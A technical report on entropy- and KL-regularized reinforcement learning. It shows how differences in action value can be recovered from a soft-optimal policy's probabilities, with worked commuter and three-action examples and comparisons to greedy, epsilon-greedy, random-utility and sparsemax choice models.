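# Recovering Advantages from Entropy-Regularized Optimal Policies

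## Values, advantages and policies with an entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a language model, to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time. Usually an engineer supplies the reward and a learning algorithm searches for good behaviour. In the inverse setting, an observer sees what an agent does in each situation, but not the reward, and tries to work out what the agent is pursuing. Two examples from Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) are economists who study how workers choose between job offers, and engineers who record expert drivers.

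An observer who sees only the actions of an agent that always takes its best option can tell which option is best, but mostly not how much worse the others are. Many agents, however, train on reward plus a bonus for randomness. The best behaviour under that objective gives each action a probability that rises with its value, so an observer can calculate differences in value from the probabilities.

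### Decision processes, values and advantages

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

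r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For example, a commuter driving home reaches a junction where she can take the highway, which gets her home in 12 minutes, or a local road, which reaches a second junction in 6. From there, she can get home in 5 minutes on Elm Street or 6 on Oak Street. The states are the junctions, the actions are the choices of road, and the reward is minus the minutes each road takes. Since the trip always ends, γ can equal 1, and the return is then minus the total travel time.

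The value V(s) of a state s under a policy is the expected return from s onward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy after that. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as the benefit of taking a once and then returning to the policy, compared with following the policy throughout.

An asterisk marks the values under the best possible policy. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equations, which define each value in terms of the values one step later:

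V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s, a)

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)]

where E is the average over next states. The ordinary advantage of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is zero for a best action and negative for every other. At the first junction the local road has a Q-value of −6 − 5 = −11 and the highway has −12, so V* is −11 and the ordinary advantages are 0 and −1. The difference between two Q-values in the same state is the action gap, here one minute. Roadworks that added ten minutes to every route home would lower V* and both Q-values by ten and leave the advantages where they were.

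### Why an ordinary problem has a deterministic solution

A greedy policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an MDP with finitely many actions and γ below 1 has a greedy policy that is optimal among all policies, including those that randomize or depend on the whole history.

An agent that randomizes in some state earns a weighted average of the Q-values there, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Moving all the probability onto a best action therefore loses nothing at that step. It loses nothing later either, because the best return available from the next state does not depend on how the agent got there. If two actions tie, the agent may randomize between them and remain optimal, but the objective does not favour this. The result requires that the agent can see the state, because an agent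 with only partial information may do better by randomizing.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a greedy agent's optimal action does not vary smoothly with the reward, the discount factor or the transition probabilities. A greedy commuter takes the local road every day whether the highway takes 12 minutes or an hour, but switches entirely if the highway time falls to just under 11 minutes. A record of a thousand trips therefore shows the sign of the action gap but not its size.

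### Entropy and temperature

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. For a policy in state s it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

with the natural logarithm. It is zero when one action has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n actions are equally likely. For an even choice between two turnings it is log 2, or about 0.69.

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which many papers call maximum entropy reinforcement learning, adds this quantity to the reward at every step. The agent then maximizes the expected value of

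Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + τ H(π(·|sₜ))]

The weight τ is called the temperature. Some papers write it as α, λ, β or 1/β, but this report always uses τ. It has the units of the reward, so in the commuter's case, a temperature of 1 makes the entropy bonus for choosing evenly between two options worth 0.69 minutes of driving. The policy that maximizes the whole sum is called the soft-optimal policy.

The sum runs over the entire future, so a soft-optimal agent will accept a somewhat lower reward to reach states where it can randomize later. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this objective with Boltzmann exploration, an older technique in which the agent randomizes at the current step but doesn't try to reach such states.

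### Soft values and the softmax policy

Counting the entropy bonus as part of the return changes the Bellman equations in one place. The soft value and soft Q-value satisfy

V_soft(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/τ)

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

and the soft-optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/τ)

where b runs over the actions available in s. The function on the right of the first equation is the log-sum-exp, and the rule in the third is the softmax.

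Both come from a small optimization problem in each state. The agent chooses probabilities π(a) to maximize Σ π(a)Q_soft(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Murphy solves it with a Lagrange multiplier κ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

Q_soft(a) − τ(1 + log π(a)) − κ = 0

Since τ and κ are the same for every action, π(a) must be proportional to exp(Q_soft(a)/τ). Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives its maximum value, the log-sum-exp.

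The log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum that is at least the largest Q-value and at most τ log n above it. Kang states this bound for τ = 1, and it scales directly to other temperatures. Kang also proves that, for γ below 1, repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equations from any bounded starting guess converges to a single solution, with the error multiplied by at most γ each round. A given reward and temperature therefore determine exactly one soft-optimal policy.

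For the commuter with τ = 1, the soft value of the second junction is log(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶), about −4.69. This is higher than the −5 of Elm Street alone because the commuter also gets a bonus for choosing at random between two similar streets. The local road then has a soft Q-value of −10.69. The highway leads straight home with no further choices, so its soft Q-value remains −12.

| At the first junction | Local road | Highway |
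|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-value | −11 | −12 |
| Ordinary advantage | 0 | −1 |
| Soft Q-value (τ = 1) | −10.69 | −12 |
| Soft advantage (τ = 1) | −0.24 | −1.55 |
| Soft-optimal probability | 79% | 21% |

The soft advantage in the table is Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). It is negative even for the better road because V_soft includes the entropy bonus for the choice at the first junction, while Q_soft includes only the bonuses from later steps. The two roads' soft advantages differ by 1.31, and their ordinary advantages differ by 1. A commuter who applied a softmax to the ordinary Q-values would therefore take the local road 73% of the time, compared with 79% for the soft-optimal commuter. The rule based on ordinary Q-values is usually called Boltzmann-rational, and it agrees with the soft-optimal rule only when later choices do not affect the comparison between the roads.

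As τ approaches zero, the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum and the soft-optimal policy becomes greedy. At τ = 0.1, the commuter takes the highway about once in 22,000 trips. Cao and colleagues describe a rising temperature as flattening the choice of actions, which is right for fixed Q-values, but soft Q-values change with τ. At very high temperatures, the commuter's probability of taking the local road approaches two thirds, not one half, because travel time hardly matters and the local road leads to two of the three possible routes.

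Unlike a greedy policy, the optimal policy at any positive temperature gives every available action some probability. An observer who waits long enough will therefore see the inferior actions too.

### Penalizing departure from a reference policy

A closely related objective replaces the preference for randomness with a preference for staying near some given behaviour. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another distribution q:

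KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if p gives any probability to an action that q rules out. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning the agent receives, at each step, its reward minus τ times the divergence of its policy from a reference policy π_ref. The same optimization as before now gives

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q_soft(s, a)/τ)

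where the soft values include the penalty in place of the bonus. The probability of an action depends on its value and also on how likely it was under the reference policy. Suppose that the commuter's reference policy at the second junction is an old habit of taking Oak Street nine times in ten. With τ = 1 she will still take it 77% of the time, although Elm Street is a minute faster.

The entropy bonus is nearly a special case of the divergence penalty. If the reference policy gives n actions equal probability, the divergence equals log n minus the entropy, so *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) describes the two objectives as the same up to a constant. The constant does not change the optimal policy in a process that runs forever with the same number of actions in every state, but it can in a process that ends. In the commuter example, the penalty subtracts the constant twice on the local road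 and once on the highway, so switching from the entropy bonus to a penalty with a uniform reference reduces her use of the local road from 79% to 65%.

Language models are often trained with a KL penalty. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning. Murphy explains the penalty as a guard against overfitting to the reward function, which in practice is an imperfect measure of what the developers want.

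### Origins and uses

The soft Bellman equations grew out of attempts to predict human behaviour. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), models decisions with as few assumptions as possible beyond agreement with measured features of the behaviour, and tests the approach on more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving. "Causal" means that an action may depend only on what the agent has seen so far. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) showed that the resulting procedure is the standard algorithm for solving an MDP with the maximum replaced by a log-sum-exp. The model also tolerates imperfect behaviour. On simulated helicopter flights with deliberately noisy control, a method that assumed an optimal pilot did poorly because no optimal trajectory matched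 the demonstrations.

Haarnoja and colleagues extended the equations to neural networks and continuous actions in an algorithm they named soft Q-learning. They used the bonus because an agent that keeps trying several good options explores better and is a better starting point for learning a new skill. Others value the smoothness of the softmax, which removes the abrupt changes of a greedy policy. Developers of language models use the KL version to keep a model close to its starting point.

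Economists derived the same formulas from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent adds a random shock hidden from the observer to each action's value, then takes the best action rather than randomizing. The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but skewed. Kang proves that with suitably scaled shocks this agent behaves identically to the entropy-regularized one, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

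### The inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A quantity is identifiable up to certain changes if unlimited data would determine it except for those changes.

Identifiability concerns what an observer could learn about the reward from unlimited data on the agent's behavior. If the agent is greedy, the observer could learn very little, because a constant reward makes every action optimal and so is consistent with any behavior, as Cao and colleagues note. The entropy bonus narrows the possibilities, but many rewards still fit the same soft-optimal policy, as both Cao and colleagues and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) emphasize. This ambiguity matters most when circumstances change. The commuter's turning probabilities are enough to imitate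 her on the present roads, but predicting her route after a new bridge opens requires knowing what she is trying to minimize.

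## Reading differences in action value from a soft-optimal policy

The softmax turns a state's soft Q-values into action probabilities. An observer can work backwards from these probabilities, because τ times the logarithm of an action's probability equals the action's soft Q-value minus the state's soft value.

### Inverting the softmax

The softmax comes from maximizing expected value plus the entropy bonus in each state. For a single decision among actions with values Q(a), the condition for the maximum, with κ as the Lagrange multiplier, is

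Q(a) − τ log π(a) − τ − κ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every action. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, merge them into a single unknown, v = τ + κ, which leaves

τ log π(a) = Q(a) − v

for every action. Only one value of v makes the probabilities add up to 1, namely the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, so v is the soft value.

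In a problem with many states, the soft Q-value takes the place of Q(a), because it already includes everything that follows the action. In every state, then,

τ log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)

The right side is the soft advantage. Nachum and colleagues prove the equation for processes with random transitions, and stress that it holds for each action separately, not only on average. Subtracting the equation for an action b from the one for an action a removes the soft value:

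τ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q_soft(s, a) − Q_soft(s, b)

The right side is the action gap. A gap of τ makes the better action e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other, and a gap of 2.3τ makes it ten times as likely. The commuter takes the local road on 78.8% of her trips and the highway on 21.2%. The logarithm of the ratio of these percentages is 1.31, which at τ = 1 is the difference between her soft Q-values of −10.69 and −12.

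Neither equation contains the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Both affect the soft Q-values, but the agent has already taken them into account. An observer who has watched the commuter only at the first junction, and doesn't know where the two roads lead, can still conclude that the local road is worth 1.31 minutes more to her than the highway. That figure includes the entropy bonus from later choices. To calculate the ordinary action gap of one minute, the observer would also need the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

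### A three-action example

Suppose an agent with τ = 0.5 chooses among three actions with soft Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. The values of exp(Q/τ) add up to 14.439, so the soft value is 0.5 × log 14.439, or 1.335.

| Action | Soft Q-value | exp(Q/τ) | Probability | τ log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 7.389 | 0.512 | −0.335 |
| Second | 0.9 | 6.050 | 0.419 | −0.435 |
| Third | 0 | 1.000 | 0.069 | −1.335 |

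The observer has only the probabilities and τ, and can calculate the gaps in Q-value from them. The gap between the first and second actions is 0.5 × log(0.512/0.419) ≈ 0.1, and the gap between the first and third is 0.5 × log(0.512/0.069) ≈ 1.0. The last column of the table lists the soft advantages, each of which is the Q-value in its row minus 1.335.

The recovery is exact only if the agent has fully optimized its objective, and an agent can come very close to the optimum while its probabilities are still noticeably off. Nachum and colleagues observe that the objective equals a constant minus τ times the KL divergence of the policy from the soft-optimal one. An agent whose training stopped at probabilities of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 would score within 0.0005 of the maximum, 1.335, but the formula would put the gap between its first and third actions at 0.92 instead of 1.0. Rare actions are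 most prone to this error because the logarithm responds to relative changes in probability.

### What the probabilities leave open

The same agent would act the same way if its soft Q-values were 101, 100.9 and 100. Its soft value would also rise by 100, so every difference would stay the same. More generally, adding the same number to every action's Q-value in a state leaves the policy unchanged, and that number can differ from state to state. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) therefore describes methods that train only a policy as solving for the optimal Q-function up to an additive constant.

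Adding a constant to every soft Q-value in a state also has no effect on what the policy learns to do there in soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of its soft Q-values. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, show that subtracting the state's average from those Q-values leaves every policy update unchanged. A neural network policy also produces a score for each action, called a logit, before it applies the softmax. For a soft-optimal policy, τ times the logits is one valid set of soft Q-values, but the constant in them is arbitrary. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) derives the best logits for a KL-penalized update and picks one solution by setting the extra constant to zero.

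The soft advantage has no such freedom if the observer knows τ. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the soft advantages in a state must satisfy

Σₐ exp(A_soft(s, a)/τ) = 1

where A_soft is the soft advantage. Raising all of them by the same amount would make the implied probabilities add up to more than 1. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns in a similar way. With n actions, the policy provides n − 1 independent numbers per state, which is just enough for n soft advantages linked by one equation. Only the soft value of the state remains open, and the policy gives no direct information about it.

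If τ is unknown, the observer learns the soft advantages only as multiples of τ. In the three-action example, an observer who wrongly assumed that τ was 1 would calculate gaps of 0.2 and 2.0. No amount of data on the policy would correct the mistake, because an agent with Q-values of 2.0, 1.8 and 0 and a temperature of 1 behaves identically. Schulman and colleagues note that rescaling the rewards can eliminate the temperature. However, the ranking of the actions and the ratios between gaps do not depend on τ, so the first action's lead over the third is ten times its lead over the second at any temperature. The observer can also compare gaps in different states this way, because the temperature is the same in every state.

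The phrase "up to a state-dependent constant and the temperature" therefore has an exact meaning. The soft Q-functions compatible with a policy are those of the form

Q_soft(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s)

for some positive number τ and some function V of the state. In a problem with 1,000 states and five actions in each, there are 5,000 soft Q-values and one temperature to find. The policy supplies 4,000 independent numbers, which leaves 1,000 constants and the temperature open.

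The formula will produce values for any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Nachum and colleagues prove the converse of their result: if τ log π(a) = Q(a) − v for every action, then π is the optimal policy for those values. Suppose someone chooses between two restaurants by rolling a die and goes to the expensive one only on a six. At τ = 1, the formula would give the other restaurant a value higher by log 5, or about 1.6. The assumption that the probabilities respond to value therefore needs separate support.

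### The greedy policy for comparison

A greedy agent always takes the first action whether the Q-values are (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0, −50). At τ = 0.5, a soft-optimal agent would take the second action 42% of the time in the first case and 12% of the time in the second. In the second case, it would take the third action with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The formula recovers the differences between that action's Q-value and the others from exact probabilities, but no realistic number of observations would include the action even once.

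From a greedy agent the observer obtains only inequalities. If the agent takes action a, then

Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b)

for every other action b. With the chosen action's value set to zero, the values of the two others could be any pair of numbers that are zero or less. The inequality also allows ties. An agent that always takes the first action may have a second one that is just as good, which is why, as Cao and colleagues put it, the observer cannot even conclude that the maximizer is unique.

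If a greedy agent uses two actions in the same state, their Q-values must be equal, but the proportions in which it uses them give no further information. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) proves that an even split over all the actions that optimal policies take is optimal, but a 90–10 split would be equally good.

Under an entropy bonus, two actions with the same soft Q-value have the same probability. Belomestny and colleagues add that the softmax approaches an even split among the best actions as the temperature falls to zero, which is true if the Q-values stay fixed. However, actions that lead to the same total reward can have different soft Q-values. Suppose a driver has two equally fast routes home, and one of them passes a junction where she can choose between two equally fast streets. That later choice adds τ log 2 to the route's soft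 Q-value, so she takes that route twice as often as the other at every positive temperature.

### The formula with a reference policy

When the agent pays a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy, the same derivation applies with log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] in place of log π(a). The result is

τ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)

where the soft value is now τ log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q_soft(s, a)/τ). In the words of Schulman and colleagues, the policy divided by the reference is the "exponentiated advantage function". The action gap between a and b is τ times the change in their log-odds from the reference policy to the trained one, so the observer needs to know both policies.

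Suppose the agent with Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 and τ = 0.5 has a reference policy that strongly favours the third action.

| Action | Soft Q-value | Reference probability | Probability | τ log π | τ log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.279 | −0.638 | 0.513 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.457 | −0.392 | 0.413 |
| Third | 0 | 0.700 | 0.264 | −0.665 | −0.487 |

The second action is now the most likely, although the first is the best. The last column gives the correct gaps of 0.1 and 1.0, but the column before it puts the first action 0.25 below the second and almost equal to the third.

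Those figures are nevertheless correct for a different definition of the reward. The KL penalty is the sum of two parts, since

−τ KL(π‖π_ref) = τ H(π) + τ Σₐ π(a) log π_ref(a)

The first part is the usual entropy bonus, and the second is an average over actions, like the expected reward. The agent therefore behaves exactly like one that receives an entropy bonus and the reward r(s, a) + τ log π_ref(a|s). If the observer counts the reference term as part of the reward, the soft value stays the same, each soft Q-value changes by τ log π_ref(a|s), and the formula becomes τ log π(a|s) again. In the example, this lowers the first action's soft Q-value by 1.15 and the second's by 0.80, because the first is less likely under the reference policy. The first action's soft Q-value was 0.1 higher than the second's and is now 0.25 lower.

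Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, use this equivalence to study robots whose human supervisors can only press an emergency stop. Many policies avoid the stop without accomplishing the task, so the robot needs a way to choose among them. They prove that staying as close as possible to an earlier policy is equivalent to entropy-regularized learning with that policy's log-probabilities as the reward. If the earlier policy is uniform, every action has the same log-probability, and the choice among policies that avoid the stop depends on entropy alone.

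The log-ratio isolates the reward that the developer supplied, while τ log π also includes the reference policy's influence, so the choice between them depends on the purpose. With a uniform reference policy, both give the same gaps between actions. If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the trained policy must too, and the action's value can't be recovered.

The log-ratio recovers whatever quantity the agent optimized at that step. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states this result for any signal, such as a reward, an advantage or a win rate. If the agent takes one improvement step using the advantages of the policy that collected its data, the log-ratio between the new policy and the old one gives those advantages, up to a constant. They generally differ from the optimal soft advantages because they are calculated for an agent that keeps following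 the old policy.

In a problem with only one decision, the Q-value is the reward, so the formula gives differences in reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) treats a language model's whole response to a prompt as one action and writes out both versions of the formula for this case. The unknown constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference in reward between two responses, which makes the log-ratio useful for training language models on human preferences.

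### The baseline of the soft advantage

Ordinary advantages under a policy average to zero over that policy's choices, because the value of a state is the average of its Q-values. The soft value also includes the entropy bonus for the current choice, so soft advantages average −τ times the entropy. In the first version of the three-action example, the average Q-value is 0.889 and the entropy is 0.892, so the soft value is 0.889 + 0.5 × 0.892 = 1.335 and the soft advantages average −0.446. Every soft advantage is negative because every action's probability is below 1, so a negative soft advantage does not imply that an action is worse than average.

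With a KL penalty, the soft value is lower than the average Q-value, and the mean soft advantage is +τ times the KL divergence. In the example with a reference policy, the average Q-value is 0.690 and the soft value is 0.487, so the mean soft advantage is 0.203. The sign is easier to interpret here because an action has a positive soft advantage exactly when the agent takes it more often than the reference policy would.

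Other papers use different baselines under similar names. Kleuker and colleagues define the soft advantage as the Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value, so it averages to zero under the policy. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) shows how to compute this quantity from an optimal policy by adding the entropy to log π, omitting the temperature for simplicity. Restoring the temperature gives 0.111, 0.011 and −0.889 for the first example, and the gaps from the best action are still 0.1 and 1.0.

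*Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) defines a "regularized advantage" by subtracting both the soft value and τ log π(a|s) from the soft Q-value. By the recovery formula, this regularized advantage is zero for every action once the policy is optimal. It measures how far training still has to go and does not show which action is better.

### Continuous actions

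If the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, π(a|s) is a probability density and the sum in the soft value becomes an integral. Haarnoja and colleagues require this integral to be finite. The recovery formula stays the same. Suppose a driver's steering angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 degrees (straight ahead) and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and τ = 0.5. The density at 0 degrees is e² times the density at 4 degrees, so the action gap between them is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Because a density can exceed 1, soft advantages can be positive even without a reference policy.

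A density also depends on the units of the action. Switching from degrees to radians multiplies every density by the same number, which shifts the soft advantages but not the gaps between them. A nonlinear change, such as describing the same manoeuvres by the tangent of the steering angle, alters the gaps too, so the observer has to use the scale on which the agent's entropy bonus was defined. The KL version avoids this problem because it uses the ratio of the policy's density to the reference policy's density at the same action, which is the same on every scale.

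## Which kinds of random behaviour reveal value gaps

The recovery formula gives a value gap for any two probabilities, even if they come from a diner who picks a restaurant by rolling a die. Whether that gap means anything depends on why the agent randomizes. An observer can recover the sizes of the gaps only if the agent's probabilities depend on them through a rule that the observer knows and can invert. An observer who knows only that a randomizing agent performs well can put upper limits on some gaps, but these limits are much less informative.

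### What good performance alone shows

Suppose the observer knows that the agent's expected return is within ε of the best possible, but not how the agent chooses. Let gap(s, a) stand for V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the ordinary action gap between a and the best action in s. Each time the agent takes a in s, the best return still open to it falls by this amount. Its total loss is the discounted sum of these falls:

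V* − V^π = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) gap(s, a)

The left side compares the optimal policy with the agent's policy π from the agent's starting point. The weight d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s) is the share of discounted time the agent spends in state s. The equation is a case of the performance difference lemma, which *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves for any two policies. The proof adds and subtracts one policy's value at every step of the other's path, which leaves only the advantages.

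No gap is negative, so no single term of the sum can exceed the whole. If the loss is at most ε, then

gap(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)ε / [d(s) π(a|s)]

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has a return within 0.1 of the optimum, spends half of its discounted time in one state, and takes a particular action there 20% of the time. That action can be at most (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.1 worse than the best one, because a larger mistake made that often would put the return more than 0.1 below the optimum. If the agent took the action only 0.2% of the time, the limit would be 10, and if it never took the action, there would be no limit.

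The inequality never shows that a gap is larger than zero, because if all actions were equally good, the agent would be within ε of the optimum whatever it did. The inequality also shows little about states that the agent seldom visits. Kakade and Langford describe the corresponding problem for learning algorithms. Improving a policy in unlikely states hardly changes the return, so an algorithm that follows the return has little to guide it there.

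The limits are loose even for common actions. In the earlier example with Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 and τ = 0.5, the agent earns 0.889 on average, a loss of 0.111. An observer who knew this loss and the action probabilities, but not that the policy was a softmax, could conclude only that the second action is at most 0.27 worse than the best and the third at most 1.6 worse. The softmax formula gives the exact gaps, 0.1 and 1.0.

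The observer also has to learn ε from something other than the agent's choices. One possible source is *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019), which limits how much reward an agent gives up for its bonus. For an entropy bonus and n actions, the limit is τ log n/(1 − γ). In the three-action example, which has only one decision, this is 0.55, about five times the actual loss, and using it as ε raises the limits on the two gaps to 1.3 and 7.9. But an observer who knows that the agent maximizes an entropy bonus can use the exact formula instead.

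### Randomness unrelated to the size of a gap

Reinforcement learning algorithms often explore with an ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks uniformly from all the actions on a fixed share of steps and takes the best action on the rest. (This ε is a probability, unrelated to the loss above.) With three actions and a share of 10%, the agent takes the best action 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time, whether the Q-values are (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0, −50). *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a policy shows which action has the highest expected value but not how far behind the others are. The softmax formula would put both other actions 3.3τ below the best, a figure that comes entirely from the exploration rate.

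Good performance still limits the gaps. If the agent faces a single decision and loses at most 0.1 by exploring, neither inferior action can be more than 3 worse than the best. If an agent randomizes only to break ties, the actions it uses have gaps of zero, but its probabilities don't determine how large the other actions' gaps are.

A similar contrast appears when people compare two recorded behaviours and say which is better, a common source of data for training AI systems. Suppose one recording has a return of 5. A perfectly reliable judge always prefers it to a recording with a return of 3, and also to one with a return of 4.9. A judge whose answers follow a softmax with τ = 1 prefers it 88% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) proves that unlimited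 comparisons from the softmax judge leave less doubt about the reward than unlimited comparisons from the reliable one. The paper adds that many other kinds of noise lack this property. A judge who gave the wrong answer in 10% of cases, however close the returns, would reveal only which return was higher.

### Hidden influences on the agent's choices

Psychologists and economists had models of random choice long before reinforcement learning. Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) starts from the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options are available. The softmax satisfies this axiom because the ratio depends only on the two options' values. McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1974) derives the same formula from a random utility model, in which each option's utility includes an independent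 Gumbel shock that the observer cannot see.

In this model the agent never makes a mistake. It takes an apparently inferior action only when that action's shock is large enough to outweigh the gap. Kang calculates that, with τ = 1 and shocks that average zero, an action's mean shock when the agent chooses it is −log π(a|s). The commuter takes the highway on 21% of her trips, and on those trips its hidden attractions are worth an average of 1.55 minutes to her. When she takes the local road, its hidden attractions are worth an average of 0.24 minutes. Adding these figures to the soft Q-values of −12 and −10.69 gives −10.45 in both cases, which is the soft value of the junction.

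Gumbel shocks are convenient but not essential. Hotz and Miller showed in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993) that a set of choice probabilities corresponds to exactly one set of value differences under much more general distributions, provided the shocks add to the values and the observer knows their distribution. This result, the Hotz–Miller inversion, lets economists estimate value differences from observed choices without first solving the agent's whole decision problem. With Gumbel shocks, the inversion is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. For most other distributions, the differences must be computed numerically.

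Normally distributed shocks are a natural alternative. With two actions and independent shocks of standard deviation σ, if the agent chooses the better action with probability p, the gap equals σ√2 times z, where z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The table compares the gaps an observer would infer under the two assumptions, with τ = 1 and σ = 1.28 so that both kinds of shock have the same standard deviation.

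| Share of choices that go to the better action | Gap with Gumbel shocks | Gap with normal shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 78.8% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.22 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 6.75 |

The assumption makes little difference for actions the agent takes fairly often, but it matters much more for rare ones, because very large shocks are less common under the normal distribution. An observer cannot tell from a single pair of actions which column is right, since either distribution can fit any share exactly. If the observer knows only that the shocks are independent and have the same distribution for every action, the probabilities still rank the actions, because the agent chooses better actions more often, but they no longer determine the value gaps.

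If the shocks are not independent, an observer can get even the ranking wrong. In a well-known example, a traveller values car and bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company adds a second bus, identical to the first except for its colour. Whatever makes the traveller favour the bus on a given day applies to both buses, so she still goes by car half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. The softmax formula would place each bus τ log 2 below the car, although she values all three equally.

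### Bonuses that drop poor actions entirely

Shannon entropy is not the only possible bonus for randomness. Another is Tsallis entropy, a family of measures whose most common version in reinforcement learning is

½(1 − Σₐ π(a|s)²)

Like Shannon entropy, it is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. Geist and colleagues note that it replaces the softmax with the sparsemax, a function that Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced for neural networks that classify data or select parts of a text. With a bonus of weight τ, the policy is

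π(a|s) = max{Q(s, a)/τ − c(s), 0}

where c(s) is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and Q includes the later Tsallis bonuses. An action whose score Q/τ falls below the threshold gets a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose that τ = 1 and the scores are 1, 0.8 and −2. To find the threshold, Martins and Astudillo sort the scores from highest to lowest and keep the first k, where k is the largest number for which 1 plus k times the kth score exceeds the sum of the first k scores. For k = 2, 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 exceeds 1.8, so the second action stays. For k = 3, 1 + 3 × (−2) = −5 is less than −0.2, so the third is excluded. The threshold is the sum of the remaining scores minus 1, divided by their number, or (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4. Subtracting it from the first two scores gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the third action has probability 0.

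The observer can recover the gap between two actions that the agent uses without taking logarithms. The gap is τ times the difference in their probabilities, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The third action could have any score up to the threshold. If the observer knows that the best score is 1, the third is at most 0.4. From the probabilities alone, the observer can conclude only that the third action is at least 0.6 worse than the first, although it is actually 3 worse.

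The next table shows how the probabilities respond when the third score falls from −2 to −4.

| How the agent chooses | Probabilities for scores 1, 0.8, −2 | Probabilities for scores 1, 0.8, −4 | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100%, 0, 0 | 100%, 0, 0 | No action is better than the first |
| ε-greedy, 10% exploration | 93.3%, 3.3%, 3.3% | 93.3%, 3.3%, 3.3% | The first action is the best |
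| Softmax, τ = 1 | 53.5%, 43.8%, 2.7% | 54.8%, 44.9%, 0.4% | Every gap exactly |
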